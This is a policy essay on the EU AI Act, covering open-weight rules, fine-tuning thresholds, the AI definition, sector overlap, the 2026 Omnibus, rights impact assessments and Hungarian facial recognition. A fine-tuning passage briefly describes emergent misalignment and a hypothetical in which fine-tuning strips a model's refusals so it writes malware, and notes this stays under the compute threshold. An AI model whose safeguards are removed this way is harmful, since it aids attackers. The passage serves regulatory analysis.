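|---|---|---|---|---|
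| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The Llama 2 figure comes from the same formula, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. In the last column, "covered" means only that the safety duties apply, since the Act does not ban publishing weights.

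The December ban looks even broader since the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which use 10^23 FLOP to decide whether a model that generates text, images or video is general-purpose. Hacker's first threshold would have required almost every open model that the Act's model rules now cover to be closed.

Hacker's argument about misuse is still serious. A company can correct a hosted model or block a customer, but it cannot recall weights from people who have copied them. Research that Hacker and Holweg cite also supports his point about accidents. Even a small amount of fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model's behaviour changes markedly in ways its trainer did not expect. Hosted models that customers can fine-tune have this weakness too, but the host can at least inspect the training data.

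The main benefit of open models, which Hacker acknowledged, is that they keep a few companies from controlling the market. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave other firms a strong model they could run on their own machines. Hacker and Holweg write that most organisations cannot afford to build a model, so they adapt an existing one. They mention Llama 3.1 70B as one of the models a company might ordinarily fine-tune. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so both Hacker's January restriction and his December ban would have applied to it.

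A ban on releasing weights would also have limited researchers, who can use the weights to study how a model works internally but usually see only its answers through hosted access. Hacker's plan would have partly offset this with a right of access, but lawmakers never adopted that right. Without it, a ban would have made independent checking harder.

A European ban would also have had limited reach. DeepSeek published its weights from China, and an EU rule against downloading them would deter a hospital or a bank but hardly anyone planning a cyberattack. The ban could have reduced misuse only if the other countries where companies develop strong models had adopted something similar, so the cautious position of January is easier to defend than the more certain one of December. Still, nobody can undo a release, which is a good reason to require testing beforehand, and a developer can do that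 without keeping the weights secret.

### Fine-tuning

A company that trains an existing model further on its own data may become the provider of a new model. If it does, it takes on a provider's duties, but Recital 109 limits these to the modification, so the company documents what it changed and which data it added. In December, Hacker asked for a presumption that companies that only fine-tune a model fall outside the model rules. The January commentary added an exception for fine-tuning that significantly changes the model's risk profile.

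The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use compute here as well. A company normally becomes a provider if its modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For DeepSeek-V3 that means about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or training on nearly 5 trillion more tokens. Hardly any company that adapts a model for its own business will train it that much. If a company modifies a systemic-risk model and cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, which is about as much as DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch.

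Suppose a company spends 10^21 FLOP on modifying DeepSeek-V3. This is enough for about 4.5 billion tokens, a large amount of text for fine-tuning, but only 0.03% of the original compute. If the company uses those tokens to teach the model to write malware and to stop refusing dangerous requests, it would become a provider under Hacker's January presumption, because the risk has plainly changed, but not under the one-third test, because the compute it used is more than a thousand times below that limit.

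The guidelines leave some room for a different answer. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, calls the one-third figure indicative and says the underlying test is whether the change materially alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could apply that test in an extreme case, but a company that had followed the one-third figure would have a decent defence.

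If a modification does not create a new model, it is also unclear who has to deal with the change. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle this. The original developer often knows nothing about the modification. Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. A chatbot is not a high-risk system, so if only the original developer counts as a provider, nobody has to test the fine-tuned model.

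They wrote their paper in response to the Commission's consultation draft, which already contained the one-third test. They compare three ways of dealing with modifications. The first treats every modification as substantial until tests show that the risks have not materially changed. This fits the logic of the Act but costs too much for small companies. The second, the Commission's, is clear and cheap but misses small changes with large effects. It also cannot measure changes that a company makes to a model's behaviour without training, for instance through standing instructions or by connecting the model to a collection of documents.

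Their own proposal, the "compute and consequence scanning" test, keeps the one-third rule and adds a short risk analysis. The company asks what could go wrong because of the modification, how serious and how likely it would be, and whether anyone would notice in time. Engineers use the same questions to look for faults in industrial products. If the scan finds a major risk, the company becomes a provider even if it used little compute. A risk such as discrimination would bring only the basic duties, while the safety duties would apply only if the modification affected systemic risks.

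Hacker and Holweg think a model that searches an ordinary company archive needs no new provider, but one that searches a nuclear regulator's files probably does. They consider fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data usually harmless. In a harder case, a maintenance assistant relies on an outdated manual and a worker gets hurt. They would leave even this serious harm to liability law, because the fault is in the choice of documents and tests of the model would probably not reveal it.

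The combined test handles the malware example better than the Commission's rule. It is also more demanding than Hacker's presumption of January 2024, which let a company assume it had no new duties unless the risk had clearly changed. Under the combined test, the company would have to scan the model after each change, even a rewrite of its standing instructions. Someone who deliberately makes a model dangerous is unlikely to report the result honestly, so the test would mainly help with careless companies. Careless companies are probably far more common than malicious ones, but many of them are the small firms whose paperwork Hacker wanted to reduce.

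## Objections outside the model rules: scope, overlap, delay and biometric surveillance

Hacker worried about the paperwork small firms would face, most of which comes from the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules apply only to products that count as AI, and he doubted that the Act's definition could separate AI from ordinary software.

### When software counts as AI

The Act's definition of an AI system comes largely from the OECD. Such a system pursues an objective and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. In December 2023, Hacker applied this wording to a spreadsheet's automatic sum function, which has an objective (a total), an input (the numbers in the column) and an output that may affect someone's decision. Only the word "infers" could exclude it, and the definition does not explain what inferring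 is. He warned that the Act would be "a Software Act" unless the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide the reading of an EU law, required both independence from human intervention and a significant capacity to learn, as he hoped they would.

The final definition includes about half of what he wanted. It requires some degree of autonomy, but says only that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a system that never learns can still be AI. Recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so the definition does not cover the spreadsheet sum.

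The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 supplied the examples Hacker had asked for. They exclude from the definition of AI standard spreadsheet software without AI features, programs that calculate an average from a survey, and simple forecasts based on past averages. They also exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression, although the Commission accepts that these methods can infer. Logistic regression is a classic credit scoring technique that uses past loans to determine how much weight to give to income or missed payments. Credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list, so a bank now has a reason to keep its old method and argue that it isn't AI. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which may disagree.

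A broad definition does less harm than Hacker's example suggests, because for most AI systems the Act requires companies to do little more than help their staff understand AI. A household budget would not need certification. The definition matters when a simple program makes a sensitive decision, such as when a university selects applicants by adding up their marks. Hacker's learning test would exclude such programs, even though hand-written rules can turn people away as unfairly as a trained model can.

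Lawmakers have not moved towards that test. The AI Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change the definition, and its list of technologies for testing bodies includes expert systems, which need not learn. It did narrow the high-risk category by changing what counts as a "safety component". AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if it is such a component or is itself the product, and AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as one unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

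### Overlap with sector law

Hacker praised the Act's alignment with sector law in December, but called that alignment "quite incomplete" after reading the text. For example, EU medical device law already requires the manufacturer of software that looks for tumours in hospital scans to manage risks, provide clinical evidence, keep technical documentation and monitor the product after sale. For most such software, a notified body, which is an independent testing organisation authorised by a member state, checks the manufacturer's work. The AI Act requires risk management, documentation and monitoring again, and adds rules on training data, logging and human oversight.

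Hacker proposed a presumption of compliance, under which authorities would assume that any manufacturer meeting the device rules on risk management also met the AI Act's. Anyone who disagreed would have to show what was missing. The Act only lets the manufacturer put both sets of checks into one file and one quality system. This saves some duplication, but the manufacturer still has to show that it meets both sets of rules.

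The Act's treatment of banks is closer to Hacker's idea. It treats a bank that follows EU financial rules on internal governance as having most of the required quality management system, except the parts on risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The bank must still meet the data quality and accuracy requirements for a credit-scoring system.

The European Parliament and Council maintain that the Act complements product law without duplicating it, because it covers risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. For example, a medical device can pass a clinical evaluation overall and still perform worse for a group that was rare in its training data. This is a good argument against presuming that a product that complies with product law also complies with the whole Act. It is a weaker argument against a presumption limited to individual requirements,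 under which a manufacturer would get credit for its existing risk management but still have to examine its data for bias.

### What companies said in 2025

Hacker returned to the problem in a study with Kilian and Costas for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, published as a white paper in October 2025 and at full length in November. They conducted 15 interviews in September and October, most lasting between 38 and 55 minutes, and held a workshop with 15 participants. They chose people from civil society and from companies of different sizes, in fields including banking, healthcare, manufacturing and cars. Two researchers coded the transcripts, grouping remarks into broader themes without starting from a fixed theory.

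Most participants supported the Act's aims. Companies complained of conflicting definitions, duplicate documentation and authorities that did not coordinate. Some described avoiding high-risk products altogether, and "calculated non-compliance" was another theme. Civil society groups defended the Act and warned that simplification could weaken it, especially on biometric surveillance. Both sides wanted earlier guidance and common standards.

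The study is good evidence that overlap causes problems in practice and of what those problems are, but it cannot show how common or costly they are. Interviewees who expect to be regulated have a reason to stress the burden, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks.

Its main remedy goes further than the 2024 presumption. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices. They mostly do not apply directly to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft. Instead, the Commission must take them into account when it writes rules under the sector's own law. Hacker and colleagues recommend moving from direct application towards the Section B approach. They also want a separate EU law on AI in employment.

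### What the AI Omnibus changed

The Omnibus adopted this approach for one sector, machinery, and looked for lighter solutions elsewhere.

| Area | After the Omnibus | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Moved to Section B, so most of the AI Act no longer applies directly | The Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Medical devices | The AI Act still applies, with its requirements checked as part of the device assessment | By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where equivalent sector rules can limit the Act's duties |
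| Credit scoring, life and health insurance | The AI Act still applies | Nothing comparable, since the new power covers only regulated products |

The power in the second row resembles Hacker's presumption, but a manufacturer cannot rely on it until the Commission has named the products and duties concerned. The limits also must not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. For cybersecurity, the Omnibus repeats an actual presumption from another law. A high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Credit scoring and insurance, two of Hacker's three original examples, gained almost nothing.

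All small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises can now use a simplified quality management system, an option previously limited to the very smallest companies. Somewhat larger firms may also use the simplified documentation that the Act already allowed for smaller ones.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She argues that the new combined assessments will save work only if there are enough notified bodies competent in both the AI Act and the relevant sector law, which are scarce. She also doubts that one horizontal standard can suit fields as different as healthcare and policing. But she praises the new ban on systems that generate sexual images without consent, because lawmakers identified a specific problem and fixed it.

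Her criticism applies to credit scoring, where the substance has hardly changed. It applies poorly to machinery, because manufacturers will be subject to a different law, and it is too early to know whether it applies to medical devices. *The AI Omnibus*, by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, makes the opposite criticism of the same reform, calling it deregulation in the name of simplification. Both complaints can be fair, since a company can gain an extra year and still not know what it will have to do when that year ends.

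### Late standards and a longer exemption

In January 2024 Hacker worried that technical standards would arrive too slowly. Standards are voluntary, but a company that follows an approved one is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. Without an approved standard, the company has to decide for itself what counts as, for example, an appropriate level of accuracy, and the authorities may disagree.

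Hacker was right about the pace of standard-setting. In February 2026, six months before the high-risk rules were due to apply, the standard for quality management was still a draft, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). The Omnibus gives late standards as one reason for postponing the rules by 16 months for the listed sensitive areas and 12 months for AI in regulated products.

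Missing standards were not the only reason for the delay, and perhaps not the main one. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli points out that the Act could legally apply without them, because companies can show compliance in other ways, but it could not work without national enforcement authorities, which many member states had not finished setting up. On her account, governments share the blame with the standards bodies. The delay also disadvantages the people the rules protect. When the Commission proposed it, Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews (2025) that biased models could deny people loans. Anti-discrimination laws still apply in the meantime, but a rejected applicant will find it harder to prove bias if nobody had to test for it.

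Hacker also objected to the exemption for high-risk systems already on the market. Under Article 111, such systems escape the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. The original cut-off was 2 August 2026. The amended article refers instead to the date on which the high-risk rules apply, so the postponement lengthens the exemption as well:

| High-risk systems | Old cut-off | New cut-off | Extension |
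|---|---|---|---|
| Listed sensitive areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | 24 months |

Under the old text, the cut-off for exempting regulated products fell in August 2026, a year before the rules for these products would have started. The new text delays the rules by one year and the cut-off by two, so the dates now match, which favours the companies.

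The exemption also covers units sold after the cut-off, provided at least one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market before it. The European Parliament and Council explain this in Recital 39, and Cuatrecasas read it the same way. A company that sells its first copy of a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027 can still sell the program in 2030 without ever testing it under the Act, as long as the design stays the same.

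Exempting older products is normal in EU product law, because manufacturers cannot design for rules that do not yet exist. This justification is weak for a system launched in late 2027, more than three years after the Act entered into force. A better defence is that software changes often, so many systems will lose the exemption at their next major update. But this gives providers a reason to delay major updates, even those that would make a system fairer. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, which the Omnibus did not move, but those for private employers and banks have no final deadline.

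### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Before using certain high-risk systems, a deployer has to assess how they could affect people's rights. It must describe how and how often it will use the system, who will be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. Hacker expected the assessment to become a box-checking exercise.

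The concern is plausible because the deployer assesses itself. It has to notify the national market surveillance authority of the results, but does not need the authority's approval before it starts using the system. A bank that has already bought a scoring system has little reason to find a serious problem with it.

Paul Friedl and Gustavo Gil Gasiola took a more favourable view on Verfassungsblog (2024) two weeks after Hacker's commentary. They welcomed the assessment duty because early versions of the Act had left deployers almost unregulated, even though the way an organisation uses a system often decides whether it does harm. But they complained that the trilogue had narrowed both who must carry out the assessment and what it must contain. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers in credit scoring and life and health insurance (artificialintelligenceact.eu,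 *Article 27*). A supermarket chain that uses AI to choose among job applicants therefore doesn't have to carry out an assessment, although its system is high-risk.

If Friedl and Gasiola are right, more deployers should have the duty. But if Hacker is right, extending it would mainly produce more forms, so it would be better to improve the assessments first.

The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, a notice of 16 November 2026, describes the draft form, a questionnaire that the AI Office developed with input from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. The questions follow the order of Article 27, and a draft explanatory notice covers matters such as who must carry out the assessment and when. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and the Commission plans an online tool to help them fill it in.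 The Omnibus made explicit that deployers can reuse relevant parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires of them.

Some of this makes box-checking more likely, because a standard form with an automated tool encourages standard answers, and text copied from a data protection assessment may barely cover discrimination. But a common form also lets an authority compare a hundred banks and notice which gave the same answer to every question. Deployers who want to take the exercise seriously also have better guidance. ECNL, a civil-society organisation, wrote *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* with the Danish Institute for Human Rights. The guide is voluntary, divides the work into five phases and is aimed mainly at public authorities.

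Hacker's prediction cannot yet be tested, because no deployer has to complete an assessment before 2 December 2027. The Commission is taking comments on the draft until 15 January 2027 and has looked for deployers to try it on their own systems. These trials may show whether the questions make sense, but volunteers are probably more conscientious than the average deployer. Organisations that changed or abandoned a system because of what they found in an assessment would be better evidence. Even after 2027 such evidence may come slowly, since Article 111 exempts operators of older systems, and "operators" includes deployers. On that wording, a bank with an unchanged scoring system from before the cut-off would not have to complete an assessment.

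### Biometric identification and Hungary

Remote biometric identification remained controversial after the December deal. Table.Media's *AI Act the hard fought compromise is in danger* (2024) reports that Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who had followed the negotiations for her parliamentary group, thought the drafted text no longer matched the agreement on crucial points. Hacker feared that national agencies would not enforce the rules against their own country's police, and gave Hungary as his example.

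The Act lets police use live biometric identification in public spaces only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a listed serious crime. They need a national law that allows it and, except in emergencies, prior permission from a court or an independent authority. Comparing stored footage with a database after the event is a high-risk use, which the Act permits under looser conditions.

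These are real safeguards, and the Act also requires an independent authority, usually the data protection authority, to supervise police use of biometrics. Hacker would answer that where the rule of law is weak, courts and agencies are weak too. The Commission receives annual reports on live identification but cannot veto a particular use. It can sue a government in the EU's Court of Justice, but that usually takes years.

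On 18 March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law banning assemblies that breach its 2021 restrictions on showing homosexuality to minors. The main target was the Budapest Pride march. The law let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended a banned event, who could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500). The Commission said it was assessing the law, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, publicly asked Hungary to let the march go ahead. On 28 June, despite a police ban, more than 100,000 people marched, according to the organisers. The police later said they would not penalise participants.

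Whether Hungary's law breaches the AI Act depends largely on how quickly police identify people. Attending a banned march is a minor offence, far less serious than the crimes for which the Act allows live identification. But Hungarian police send still images to a forensic institute, which searches a national database for a match, so the government could argue that the identification isn't live. Civil rights groups argued that a match can come quickly enough to count as live, because the Act's definition of live identification includes short delays.

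If the government's reading is correct, the safeguards will not apply for a long time. The Act requires authorisation and a link to a criminal offence for identification after the event, but these conditions are part of the high-risk rules, which now start to apply on 2 December 2027. Hungary's police have used facial recognition since 2016. Because their system is for public authorities and already in service, it might not have to comply until August 2030.

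The episode shows that a member state was willing to write facial recognition into a law against a peaceful march, which supports Hacker's choice of example. It does not show that a national AI supervisor failed, because member states did not have to name their supervisors until August 2025, after the march. The episode also went further than Hacker had feared. He worried that an agency would be too timid to control the police, but here parliament itself had extended the police's powers, so an agency that objected would have had to set aside a national law in favour of an EU one.

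The EU responded slowly, as Hacker would have expected. The march took place before the Commission had reached any public conclusion under the AI Act. The Commission had sued Hungary in 2022 over the 2021 restrictions, but the Court had still not ruled by the day of the march. In November 2025, Hacker and colleagues put retrospective biometric identification first among their policy topics. The following summer, the Omnibus gave the AI Office new powers over some AI systems but left national authorities to supervise the police's own systems.
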